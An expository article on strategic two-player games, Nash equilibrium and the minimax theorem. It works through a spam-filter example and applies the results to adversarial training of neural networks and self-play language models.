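# Strategic two-player games and Nash equilibrium in adversarial learning

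## Strategic games, payoffs and Nash equilibrium defined

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the outcome of one party's decision depends on what other parties decide. Its basic model is the strategic game, which consists of a list of players, the actions open to each, and a score for each player under every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only its own action. The concept is named after the mathematician John Nash, who defined it for any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). The idea is older, and Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, traces it at least to Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 work on competing producers.

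Machine learning researchers apply the same definitions to adversarial learning, in which two learners, or a learner and an attacker, optimise opposing objectives during training. For example, one network may generate images while a second learns to tell them from photographs. In spam filtering, the attackers are people who rewrite their messages to get past the filter.

Ordinary training does not require game theory. An engineer chooses a loss function, which measures how badly a model does on some data, and an algorithm searches for parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that make the loss small. The loss depends only on the parameters and the data, so the best parameters are well defined before the search begins, even if they are hard to find.

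Suppose a spam filter has time to inspect either the words of a message or its links, and a spammer can hide the trick in either place. We can't say which choice is best for either of them without knowing what the other does. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, described the same difficulty for two neural networks. Each network's cost depends on both sets of parameters, but each network controls only its own, so Goodfellow treated the situation as a game rather than an optimisation problem.

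### Players, actions and payoffs

In a strategic two-player game, also called a normal-form game, each player has a set of actions and a payoff function. Player 1 has A₁ and u₁, and player 2 has A₂ and u₂. Each payoff function assigns a real number to every pair (a₁, a₂), with a₁ from A₁ and a₂ from A₂. Each player's payoff can therefore depend on both actions, although the player chooses only one of them. The game is finite if both action sets are finite.

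In the spam example the filter is player 1 and the spammer is player 2. Each has two actions, so the game is finite and a table with four cells describes it completely. Suppose the filter catches the following shares of spam:

| | Spammer hides the trick in words | Spammer hides the trick in links |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter inspects words** | 90% | 20% |
| **Filter inspects links** | 40% | 80% |

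The filter's payoff is the catch rate and the spammer's is the negative of that rate, so each cell needs only one number. A filter that inspects the wrong place still catches some spam, because a few messages are detectable wherever the filter checks.

Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, define a strategic game as a model in which each player chooses a plan of action once and for all, without knowing the other players' plans. The players can choose at different times. If an engineer sets a spam filter on Monday and the spammer writes on Tuesday without knowing the setting, the game is still strategic. It becomes a different game if the spammer can probe the filter before writing. If the filter always inspected the same place, a spammer who knew the place would hold the filter's catch rate to at most 40%.

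Each player chooses only once, but as Osborne points out, an action may be a contingent plan that specifies what the player will do in every circumstance that could arise. For example, a filter could inspect words when the sender is unknown and links when the sender is familiar. That rule is a single action, and a filter that can set its inspection separately for the two kinds of sender has four actions instead of two. A whole game of chess fits into the model in the same way, with each action specifying a reply to every position. The set of actions becomes enormous, but the definitions do not change.

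### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

When the opponent's action is fixed, a player faces an ordinary optimisation problem. An action a₁ is a best reply (also called a "best response") to a₂ if no other action in A₁ gives player 1 a higher payoff against a₂. A player may have several best replies to the same action. Against spam that hides its trick in words, the filter's only best reply is to inspect words, which gives it a payoff of 90% instead of 40%.

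A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions (a₁∗, a₂∗) in which each is a best reply to the other. Written out, two inequalities must hold together:

u₁(a₁∗, a₂∗) ≥ u₁(a₁, a₂∗) for every a₁ in A₁

u₂(a₁∗, a₂∗) ≥ u₂(a₁∗, a₂) for every a₂ in A₂

The first line varies player 1's action and holds player 2's fixed, and the second does the reverse. Neither line covers a joint change, so two players at an equilibrium may both be able to do better by changing their actions together. In Nash's terms, one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself.

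Osborne uses a thought experiment to explain why we might expect players to reach a Nash equilibrium. Each role has a large population of individuals, from which chance draws new opponents in every period. If play settles down, so that everyone in a given role always takes the same action, then each individual knows from experience what to expect and can be content only if its own action is a best reply. The settled pattern is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the argument gives no reason to think that play will settle.

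The spam game has no Nash equilibrium in single actions, because in each of the table's four cells exactly one player gains by switching. When the filter inspects words and the trick is in the words, the catch rate is 90%. The spammer gains by moving the trick to the links, which lowers the rate to 20%. The filter then gains by inspecting links, which raises the rate to 80%. The spammer responds by moving the trick back to the words, which lowers it to 40%, and the filter returns to inspecting words, which brings it back to 90%.

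### Mixed strategies and the solution of the spam game

The way out is to let the players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy is a single action, or equivalently a mixed strategy that gives one action probability 1. The two players draw their actions independently. If player 1 uses the distribution α₁ and player 2 uses α₂, the expected payoff of player i is

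Uᵢ(α₁, α₂) = Σ α₁(a₁) · α₂(a₂) · uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. A Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies satisfies the same two inequalities as before, with expected payoffs in place of payoffs and distributions in place of actions. Ranking gambles by their expected payoff is an assumption about the players, though a mild one for a filter that handles thousands of messages and whose owner cares about the overall catch rate.

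Let the filter inspect words with probability p, and let the spammer use words with probability q. The expected catch rate is

C(p, q) = 0.9pq + 0.2p(1 − q) + 0.4(1 − p)q + 0.8(1 − p)(1 − q),

which simplifies to 0.8 − 0.6p − 0.4q + 1.1pq.

Solving the game requires a result from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). A combination of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies. This is because the expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so a player could raise it by dropping any inferior action. A player who randomises between two actions in equilibrium must therefore earn the same expected payoff from both.

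If the filter inspects words with probability p, a spammer who puts the trick in the words faces a catch rate of 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p. Putting the trick in the links gives a catch rate of 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. The two rates are equal when 1.1p = 0.4, so p = 4/11, or about 36%.

The spammer's probability, q, comes from the filter's payoffs in the same way. Inspecting words catches 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q of the spam, and inspecting links catches 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.4q. These are equal when 1.1q = 0.6, so q = 6/11, or about 55%. Putting either player's probability into its equation gives a catch rate of 32/55, or about 58.2%.

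At this pair, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The filter catches 58.2% of the spam whatever it does against q = 6/11, and also whatever the spammer does against p = 4/11. There is no other equilibrium. If p were above 4/11, the spammer's only best reply would be links, and the filter's only best reply to that would be never to inspect words, which contradicts p being above 4/11. A value of p below 4/11 leads to a contradiction in the same way, and the same reasoning shows that q must be 6/11.

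Oddly, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs, and this also holds in much larger games. If engineers perfect the inspection of words, so that the 90% in the table becomes 100%, the filter inspects words slightly less often than before (p = 1/3), because fewer word inspections are now enough to make the spammer indifferent. The spammer's use of words falls to one half, and the overall catch rate rises by less than two points, to 60%.

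Every choice earns the filter 58.2% in equilibrium, so the filter has no positive reason to inspect words with probability 4/11. Osborne concedes this objection to mixed equilibria and calls it a lack of robustness. The probabilities still matter because the spammer could exploit a different choice. If the filter moved to p = 1/2, its catch rate would not change against the spammer's current strategy, but the spammer could then put every trick in the links and cut the rate to 50%. The game theorist John Harsanyi gave a more formal answer to the objection in 1973 by perturbing each player's payoffs by small random amounts that only that player can see. In the perturbed game a player typically has one strictly best action, and as the perturbations shrink, the pattern of play approaches the mixed equilibrium. Osborne adds an interpretation in which nobody randomises. A mail provider with eleven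 servers could set four of them permanently to inspect words and seven to inspect links, and a spammer who cannot tell which server will receive a message faces the same odds.

### Zero-sum, general-sum and approximate equilibrium

A game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero for every pair of actions, so that u₂ = −u₁. One function then describes the whole game, and the two equilibrium inequalities join into a chain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in the form that is usual in machine learning. If R(μ, ν) is the payoff to the maximising player, who uses μ against the minimising player's ν, then (μ∗, ν∗) is a Nash equilibrium when

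E[R(μ, ν∗)] ≤ E[R(μ∗, ν∗)] ≤ E[R(μ∗, ν)] for all μ and ν,

where E stands for the expected value. The middle term is the value of the game, the payoff that the maximiser can guarantee and the minimiser can hold it to. In the spam game it is 58.2%.

A finite zero-sum game is usually written as a payoff matrix A. When the players choose row i and column j, the row player receives A_ij and the column player receives −A_ij. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) tests language models on games in this form. Each model receives a randomly generated matrix and must return a mixed strategy for each player. Its score depends on how close the pair of strategies is to a Nash equilibrium. The spam game would be a two-by-two instance of this task.

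A game whose payoffs always add up to the same constant can be treated as zero-sum. For example, a spammer would more naturally count the share of messages that get through, which is 100% minus the catch rate, and then the two payoffs add up to 100% in every cell. Subtracting 100% from the spammer's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing any best reply. More generally, adding to a player's payoff any amount that does not depend on that player's own action does not change its best replies or, therefore, the equilibria.

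In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not sum to zero, and their interests may partly coincide. Osborne gives a small example in which two players each choose B or C. The players could be two programs that must each adopt one of two message formats. Both earn 1 if they choose B, 2 if they choose C, and 0 if their choices differ. Both (B, B) and (C, C) are Nash equilibria, since a player who switches alone earns 0, although both players prefer (C, C). In a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, each player chooses B with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3. Combining strategies from different equilibria of a general-sum game may not produce another equilibrium. Here, if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both earn 0. Nash noted in 1950 that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give each player the same expected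 payoff, and that this can fail in other games.

Exact equilibria are rare in practice, because computers round numbers and training stops early. An approximate equilibrium allows each player a small possible gain. For a stated amount ε, a pair (α₁, α₂) is an ε-approximate equilibrium if

U₁(α₁, α₂) ≥ U₁(β₁, α₂) − ε for every strategy β₁ of player 1, and

U₂(α₁, α₂) ≥ U₂(α₁, β₂) − ε for every strategy β₂ of player 2.

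If the filter rounds 4/11 to 0.36 and the spammer rounds 6/11 to 0.55, the filter could gain about 0.3 percentage points by always inspecting words, and the spammer about 0.2 points by always using words. The rounded pair is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε of roughly 0.3 points. If both players toss a fair coin instead, the catch rate is 57.5%, slightly below the value, but the filter could gain 2.5 points by changing strategy alone and the spammer 7.5, so ε is 7.5 points. A pair of strategies can thus have a payoff close to the value without being close to equilibrium.

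Both inequalities must hold. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) states the condition "for some" player, which is evidently a slip. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) correctly states it for every player. In each cell of the spam table, one of the two players is already making a best reply, so under the "for some" wording all four cells would count as approximate equilibria with ε = 0, including the cell in which the filter catches 90% and the spammer could cut that to 20% with a single change.

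### From payoff tables to trained models

To describe two learning systems as a strategic game, one replaces actions with parameter vectors and payoffs with negative losses. Learner 1 has parameters θ₁ and a loss L₁(θ₁, θ₂); learner 2 has θ₂ and L₂(θ₁, θ₂). Setting u₁ = −L₁ and u₂ = −L₂ turns the minimising of a loss into the maximising of a payoff, and the inequalities change direction. A pair (θ₁∗, θ₂∗) is a Nash equilibrium if

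L₁(θ₁∗, θ₂∗) ≤ L₁(θ₁, θ₂∗) for every θ₁, and

L₂(θ₁∗, θ₂∗) ≤ L₂(θ₁∗, θ₂) for every θ₂.

A recent example is *DUEL*, a training method from Meta AI (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). It starts with two copies of the same vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. For each image, one copy, the Challenger, writes a true claim and a minimally altered false one. The other copy, the Solver, judges whether each claim is true. The Solver adjusts its parameters θ to maximise an objective V(θ, φ), while the Challenger adjusts its parameters φ to minimise the same objective.

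The players' actions are their parameters, not the Solver's answers. The Solver's parameter vector θ determines how it will respond to any claim about any image, so θ is a contingent plan in Osborne's sense. The game therefore satisfies the rule that players choose without seeing each other's choice, even though the Solver reads a claim before it answers.

DUEL also illustrates the remark about added amounts. The Challenger earns a bonus for keeping its false claim close to the true one. V subtracts this bonus, but the reward that trains the Solver leaves it out, so the two players' rewards do not sum to zero. The game can still be treated as zero-sum, because the bonus depends only on what the Challenger writes and so does not change the Solver's best replies.

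Designers can sometimes choose which game to use. Two recent methods train language models through a game in which an attacker writes harmful prompts and a defender must answer them safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single reward that the defender maximises and the attacker minimises, which makes the game zero-sum. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the attacker and defender separate rewards and models the exchange as a sequence in which the defender moves second. Its solution concept is stricter than Nash equilibrium because the defender must reply optimally to every possible prompt. If the sequence is rewritten as a strategic game, the defender's equilibrium inequality does not constrain replies to prompts that the attacker never sends, because those replies do not affect the expected payoff.

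The larger change is that each learner has infinitely many pure strategies, because parameters are real numbers, so no table can list them. Suppose the filter in the spam game has one trainable parameter, the probability p of inspecting words, and the spammer has one, q. Each action set is now the interval from 0 to 1, and the payoff is C(p, q). The pair (4/11, 6/11), which was a mixed-strategy equilibrium of the finite game, is a pure-strategy equilibrium of the new game because choosing p = 4/11 is now a single action.

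Whether a strategy is pure or mixed depends on what counts as an action. If the actions are parameter vectors, a language model that samples its answers at random is still playing a pure strategy. A mixed strategy in that game is a probability distribution over parameter vectors, and so over differently trained models. Barnett remarks that this becomes strange when the model's own purpose is to produce a distribution. Qiu and colleagues state that their game has a mixed equilibrium under standard assumptions of compactness and continuity. However, their training produces one Solver and one Challenger, which is a pure pair, and the result does not imply that any pure pair is an equilibrium.

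In the one-parameter spam game, C(p, q) is linear in p, so a filter that draws p at random does exactly as well as one that uses the average of its draws. A neural network's loss is not linear in its weights, and averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Mixed strategies over networks can therefore produce outcomes that pure ones can't, but they take much more memory and compute.

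The infinite game is an idealisation. Oliehoek and colleagues observe that computers store parameters as floating-point numbers, of which there are only finitely many, so any network game on a real machine is finite. Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies therefore applies. But a network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 pure strategies, too many to enumerate even to find a best reply to one fixed opponent.

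## Why equilibria exist and what they guarantee, 1928 to 1953

The spam game has no equilibrium in single actions but does have one in mixed strategies. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, that every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Nash extended this result to all finite games in 1950, and within three years other mathematicians had found conditions under which games with infinite action sets also have equilibria. An equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it far less in other games than in zero-sum games.

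### The minimax theorem

Suppose player 1 of a zero-sum game must announce its mixed strategy α (the probabilities, not the action it will draw) before player 2 chooses β. Player 2 then picks the reply that is worst for player 1, so player 1 should announce the strategy with the best worst case. This guarantees player 1 the maximin, max_α min_β U(α, β), where U is player 1's expected payoff. If player 2 has to announce first instead, player 1 can obtain the minimax, min_β max_α U(α, β).

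Announcing first can't help a player in a zero-sum game, so the maximin is never above the minimax. To prove this, take any α and β. Then

min_β′ U(α, β′) ≤ U(α, β) ≤ max_α′ U(α′, β).

The left end of the inequality depends only on α and the right end only on β, so the inequality still holds when we choose α to maximize the left end and β to minimize the right end. The two ends are then the maximin and the minimax.

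In single actions the two numbers can be far apart. A filter that announces "words" catches 20% of the spam and one that announces "links" catches 40%, so its maximin is 40%. A spammer who announces "words" faces a catch rate of 90% and one who announces "links" faces 80%, so the minimax is 80%. Von Neumann proved that the gap always closes if the players can randomise:

max_α min_β U(α, β) = min_β max_α U(α, β).

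Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, restates the minimax theorem geometrically, as the claim that a function linear in each player's probabilities has a saddle point. A saddle point is a pair of strategies where the function is at a maximum in one player's direction and at a minimum in the other's. The function's value at that point is the value of the game.

The hard part is to show that the maximin can't be strictly below the minimax. The proof sketched here differs from von Neumann's and is easier to draw. The claim is that, for any target catch rate v, either the spammer has a mixture that keeps the catch rate below v whatever the filter does, or the filter has a mixture that guarantees at least v.

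Each spammer strategy corresponds to a point in the plane. The horizontal coordinate is the catch rate if the filter inspects words, and the vertical coordinate is the catch rate if it inspects links. Hiding the trick in words gives the point (90, 40), hiding it in links gives (20, 80), and mixtures of the two fill the segment between them. The spammer can keep the catch rate below v, whatever the filter does, exactly when some point on the segment has both coordinates below v and so lies in the quadrant below and to the left of (v, v).

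If no point does, the segment and the quadrant do not overlap. Both are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a straight line separates them. We can write this line as w₁x + w₂y = c, with the quadrant on the lower side. Neither weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends indefinitely to the left and downwards. We can therefore scale the weights to add up to 1 and treat them as probabilities. A filter that inspects words with probability w₁ and links with probability w₂ catches at least v against every point on the segment.

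This proves the claim, and the theorem follows. If the maximin were below the minimax, we could choose a target strictly between them. The filter could not secure that target and the spammer could not hold the filter below it, which contradicts the claim. The same argument works for larger games, with the plane replaced by a space that has one coordinate for each of player 1's actions.

The picture also gives the value of the spam game. For a target of 50%, the spammer would have to use words with a probability both below 3/7 and above 3/4, which is impossible, so the filter can secure 50%. For a target of 60%, the spammer can stop the filter by using words with any probability between 1/2 and 4/7. The value is 58.2%, the target at which the segment just touches the corner of the quadrant. The separating line at that target has weights 4/11 and 7/11, the filter's equilibrium probabilities.

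### What equilibrium gives a zero-sum player

Let (α∗, β∗) be an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with value v. Since β∗ is player 2's best reply to α∗, every other strategy β gives player 1 at least as much as β∗ does, so U(α∗, β) ≥ v for every β. Player 1 therefore earns at least v on average by playing α∗, whether player 2 chooses β skilfully, carelessly or at random.

The guarantee is only a minimum, and a player who relies on it may miss a much better result. Against a spammer who always uses words, the equilibrium filter catches only 58.2% of spam, while a filter that always inspected words would catch 90%. The guarantee also covers only the actions in the table, so the 58.2% does not apply to a spammer who hides the trick in an image.

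Best replies also explain why every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has the same value. If (α′, β′) is another equilibrium, then

U(α∗, β∗) ≤ U(α∗, β′) ≤ U(α′, β′).

The first inequality holds because β∗ is the minimiser's best reply to α∗, and the second because α′ is the maximiser's best reply to β′. Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequalities, so both equilibria have the value v.

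Pairing a strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. Neither player can gain by deviating from (α∗, β′), because α∗ guarantees at least v against any strategy and β′ concedes at most v to any strategy. For example, suppose the spammer can also use attachments, of which the filter catches 55% when it inspects words and 60% when it inspects links. The spammer now has several equilibrium strategies, including mixing words and links in the ratio 6 to 5 as before and mixing words and attachments in the ratio 1 to 10. The filter can use 4/11 without knowing which of these the spammer has chosen, because 4/11 is optimal against both.

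Nash called a game "solvable" if its equilibria can be exchanged in this way, and noted in 1951 that two-player zero-sum games always are. Each side can therefore work out its strategy alone. An engineer who has computed an equilibrium strategy for a filter can deploy it without knowing how or whether the spammer computed a strategy.

### Nash's existence theorem

At the Nobel committee's 1994 seminar on Nash's work, Harsanyi remarked that zero-sum games have very few real applications outside the military (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had covered other games in their 1944 book, but only by assuming that players form coalitions and make binding agreements. Their solution for such games was the stable set, but some of these games have no stable set.

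Nash left out agreements between players but kept the requirement that each player's strategy be a best reply to the others'. His definition of equilibrium applies whether or not the payoffs add up to zero, and he proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The 1951 proof, given below for two players, defines a rule for adjusting strategies and shows that the rule leaves some combination of strategies unchanged.

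1. Start from any pair of mixed strategies. For each action a of player i, let gᵢ(a) be the amount that player i would gain by switching to a, or zero if the switch would not help.

2. Shift probability towards the actions with positive gains. If sᵢ(a) is the old probability of a, the new one is

   sᵢ′(a) = (sᵢ(a) + gᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ gᵢ(b)),

   where the sum runs over all of player i's actions b. The new numbers are again probabilities, and they depend continuously on the old ones.

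3. Apply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The set of all pairs of mixed strategies is convex, closed and bounded, and Brouwer proved that every continuous map from such a set into itself leaves at least one point where it was.

4. Show that such a point is an equilibrium. At least one of the actions that a mixture uses pays no more than the mixture's average, and so has a gain of zero. The rule divides that action's probability by 1 + Σ gᵢ(b). The probability can stay the same only if all the gains are zero, and then player i has no profitable switch.

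The rule is useful for the proof but is a poor method of finding the equilibrium. Suppose both players in the spam game start by choosing words or links with equal probability. The filter could gain 2.5 points by switching to links, so the rule lowers its probability of inspecting words from 0.5 to 0.488, towards the equilibrium value of 0.364. The spammer could gain 7.5 points by switching to links, so the rule lowers its probability of choosing words from 0.5 to 0.465. But the spammer's equilibrium value is 0.545, so this change moves it further from equilibrium. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that repeating Nash's rule does not in general lead to an equilibrium.

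Nash's 1950 proof was shorter. It assigns to each pair of strategies the set of all best replies to it. Any mixture of best replies is also a best reply, so this set is convex. A theorem Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941 then implies that some pair belongs to its own set of best replies.

### What fails when the payoffs do not add up to zero

One of the examples in Nash's 1951 paper shows how much is lost. With the actions renamed, the payoffs (row player first) are:

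| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Bottom** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability 1/4, the column player chooses Left with probability 3/8, and each has an expected payoff of −1/4. The row player's payoff is 1, 2 or −1/4 depending on the equilibrium, so the game has no single value. As in the game of the two message formats, the equilibrium strategies aren't interchangeable either. If the row player follows (Bottom, Right) and the column player follows (Top, Left), they end up at (Bottom, Left), where the row player gets −4 and the column player gets −1.

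Equilibrium strategies also no longer protect against arbitrary opponents. A row player who chooses Bottom expects 2 in equilibrium but gets −4 if the column player chooses Left. The mixed equilibrium strategy still averages −2.75 against Left. The row player's safest strategy is to choose Top with probability 3/4, which guarantees an average of −1/4 whatever the column player does. The column player's safest strategy is to choose Left with probability 5/8. These two strategies are not an equilibrium, because the row player would do better against the column player's mixture by always choosing Top. In a zero-sum game the safest strategies are the equilibrium strategies, but here neither player's safest strategy is part of any equilibrium.

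The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the players should choose. Nash wrote that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" (Top, Left), without giving details. In Kuhn and colleagues, the economist Eric van Damme attributes the tendency to risk. If only one player switches away from (Top, Left), that player loses 5 or 6 points, depending on which player it is, and the product of the two losses is 30. At (Bottom, Right), the losses are 3 and 2, and their product is 6. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later made the larger product their criterion for choosing between equilibria in games of this size, a sensible addition to Nash's theory that doesn't follow from it.

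Some equilibria are also fragile. In another of Nash's examples, both players earn 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the opponent will choose the first action by mistake, the first action is strictly better. Selten's "trembling-hand perfect" equilibrium, a stricter concept from the 1970s, excludes cases like this by requiring an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in games where players make small mistakes.

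In adversarial learning, the choice of rewards therefore affects how a defender fares against attackers it did not train with. If the attacker and defender have separate rewards, a defender in equilibrium plays a best reply to the attacker it trained with, but has no guaranteed minimum payoff against a different one. Pairing the defender from one run with the attacker from another need not give an equilibrium. An engineer can restore the guarantee by training the defender as if the attacker's only aim were to lower the defender's payoff, but the defender then prepares for attacks that no real attacker would find worthwhile.

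### Infinite action sets

A game with infinitely many actions may have no equilibrium. If two players each name a number and the larger number wins, every choice loses to a larger one. Classifiers can have the same problem. If a network with a logarithmic loss separates its training examples perfectly, doubling its last-layer weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss further. With unbounded weights, it therefore has no best reply and can't be part of an equilibrium.

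Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces and used it to prove the minimax theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria in mixed strategies for continuous games. In these games, the payoffs are continuous and each action set is compact, which for a set of parameter vectors means closed and bounded.

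Barnett describes a proof that needs no new fixed-point theorem. The proof replaces each action set with a finite grid and takes an equilibrium of the resulting finite game, which exists by Nash's theorem. Since the payoffs are continuous, this is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, and ε shrinks toward zero as the grid becomes finer. Compactness ensures that some sequence of these approximate equilibria converges, and at the limit neither player can gain anything by deviating.

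The equilibrium may have to be mixed. Suppose a hider picks a point x between 0 and 1, a guesser names a point y, and the guesser pays the hider (x − y)². No pair of single points is an equilibrium, because the hider would move if the guess were right and the guesser would move if it were wrong. In the mixed equilibrium, the guesser always names 1/2 and the hider picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the value of the game is 1/4.

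A pure equilibrium exists if the action sets are convex as well as compact and the payoff is also concave in the maximiser's action and convex in the minimiser's. Concave means that the graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, and convex means that it never rises above that line. *Minimax Theorems* (Fan, 1952), a report that appeared as a journal article in 1953, is a well-known source for theorems of this type. Sion also credits Hellmuth Kneser and Claude Berge with versions for concave-convex functions.

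For ordinary parameter vectors, we can derive the pure equilibrium from Glicksberg's result. Suppose a mixed equilibrium has value v, and replace each player's mixture with its average action. A concave function's value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points. The maximiser's average action therefore does at least as well as the mixture against every reply, so it guarantees at least v. By the same reasoning, the minimiser's average action limits the maximiser to at most v, so the two average actions form a pure equilibrium. The argument fails for the guessing game because the hider's payoff is convex in x instead of concave. The hider's average action of 1/2 would give a payoff of 0 against a guess of 1/2.

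Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, show that many of the later minimax theorems, including those of Kneser and Fan, are easy consequences of von Neumann's theorem for finite games. For neural networks, it still matters which conditions hold:

| Condition | Theorems that require it | Do neural networks meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compact action sets | Glicksberg, Fan | Yes, if engineers bound the weights |
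| Continuous payoffs | Glicksberg, Fan | Usually, if the weights and data are bounded |
| Payoff concave in the maximiser's parameters and convex in the minimiser's | Fan | No, except in special cases such as linear models |

A network with two hidden units shows why the last condition fails. Let the network compute max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). With weights (1, −1) it outputs the absolute value of x, and with weights (−1, 1) it outputs the same function. The average of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), and that network outputs zero for every x. If the task is to compute the absolute value, the loss is zero at both weight vectors but positive at their average, so it is not convex in the weights.

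Letting the players choose among all functions, instead of among the weights of a fixed network, might restore the right shape, but Barnett points out that the function spaces are then no longer compact. A zero-sum game between networks with bounded weights still has a value, and its equilibrium strategies have the floor and the exchange property, because the derivations above did not assume a finite game. But these strategies may be mixtures of many networks, and the theorems do not guarantee the same properties for the single network that training usually produces.

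### Arguments for calling an equilibrium a solution

Proving that an equilibrium exists doesn't explain why anyone should play it. Nash gave two reasons in his 1950 doctoral thesis, and according to Kuhn and colleagues, he never published them elsewhere.

One reason concerns rational players who face the game once and know its full structure. Suppose a theory predicts what they will do, and they can work out the prediction themselves. If the prediction were not an equilibrium, at least one player would gain by departing from it, which would make the prediction false. Nash therefore concluded that a rational prediction must be an equilibrium. But he assumed that the prediction is unique, and his own example with Top and Bottom has three equilibria. The argument rules out predictions that aren't equilibria but doesn't show that a correct prediction exists. Nash described this reading as "quite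 strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation."

Rationality alone is not enough. In the same example, the row player may choose Bottom because it expects Right, while the column player chooses Left because it expects Top. Each choice is a best reply to what the player expects, and each expectation is reasonable, since a rational opponent could well choose that way. But the players end up with −4 and −1.

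In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out what players would have to know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. A player is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and it knows a fact if it assigns that fact probability 1. In the simplest case, each player is rational and knows both its own payoff function and what the other will do. Each choice is then a best reply to the other, so the choices are a Nash equilibrium.

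Their main result for two players allows each to be uncertain about the other's action. A player's conjecture is a probability distribution over the other's actions, so it has the same form as a mixed strategy, although nobody needs to randomise. If both players know the payoff functions and each other's conjectures, and each knows that the other is rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This is because the column player, knowing the row player's payoffs and conjecture and that the row player is rational, gives positive probability only to actions that are best replies to the row player's conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed, and these are exactly the conditions for a mixed equilibrium.

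For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger need only mutual knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact. They do not need common knowledge, in which everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, though many economists had assumed that equilibrium requires it. With three or more players, they require common knowledge of the conjectures, and also that the players' beliefs differ only because their information does. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can arrive at an equilibrium by accident. They are also hard to meet. The players who ended up with −4 and −1 could both be rational and know the payoffs, but they did not know each other's conjectures. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know a salesman's conjecture by knowing the salesman's statistics on customers, but most attackers and defenders have no comparable source.

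Nash's other reason assumes much less about the players, who don't have to understand the game. It is the origin of Osborne's thought experiment about large populations, but Nash's version also covers mixed equilibria. If the average frequency of each action in a population is stable, and participants use only the actions with the highest payoff, then the frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. In Kuhn and colleagues, Selten and Peter Hammerstein apply this reading to animals and plants, which inherit their strategies. They report a theorem that, in a standard genetic model, only a Nash equilibrium can withstand every possible mutation.

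However, Jörgen Weibull shows in the same seminar that whether stability implies equilibrium depends on how participants revise their actions. If they only imitate actions already in use, a population in which everyone uses the same action will never change, even if it is not in equilibrium because an unused action would give a higher payoff. But if all actions are present at the start and the process converges under imitation of above-average actions, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

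Nash assumed that the frequencies settle down, and this can fail too. Milionis and colleagues consider deterministic rules that change the players' strategies continuously and leave every Nash equilibrium unchanged. They call such a rule convergent if some continuous quantity falls steadily until play reaches an equilibrium, and has a single value on each connected set of equilibria. This is stricter than requiring every path to end at an equilibrium. They give a game with three actions per player for which no such rule is convergent in this sense, though their result doesn't cover rules that involve chance. The game is unusual because its equilibria form a closed loop. When the equilibria are isolated points, a convergent rule exists, but the one they construct requires an equilibrium as an input.

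A player in a zero-sum game has a further reason to use an equilibrium strategy, because it guarantees an expected payoff of at least v. This guarantee doesn't depend on the opponent's knowledge, rationality or experience. We can't use it to predict what the opponent will do, and it holds only in zero-sum games or games that we can treat as zero-sum.

### Trained models instead of reasoners

Nash's argument about rational prediction and the conditions for conjectures don't explain why a generator and a discriminator would be in equilibrium, because neither works out a theory of rational play and their training requires no beliefs about each other's payoffs. Both explanations may still apply to the engineers and spammers who choose the models. It is less clear whether they apply to a language model that reasons in text about its opponent. The model would have to know what its opponent expects,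 and training against that opponent does not ensure this.

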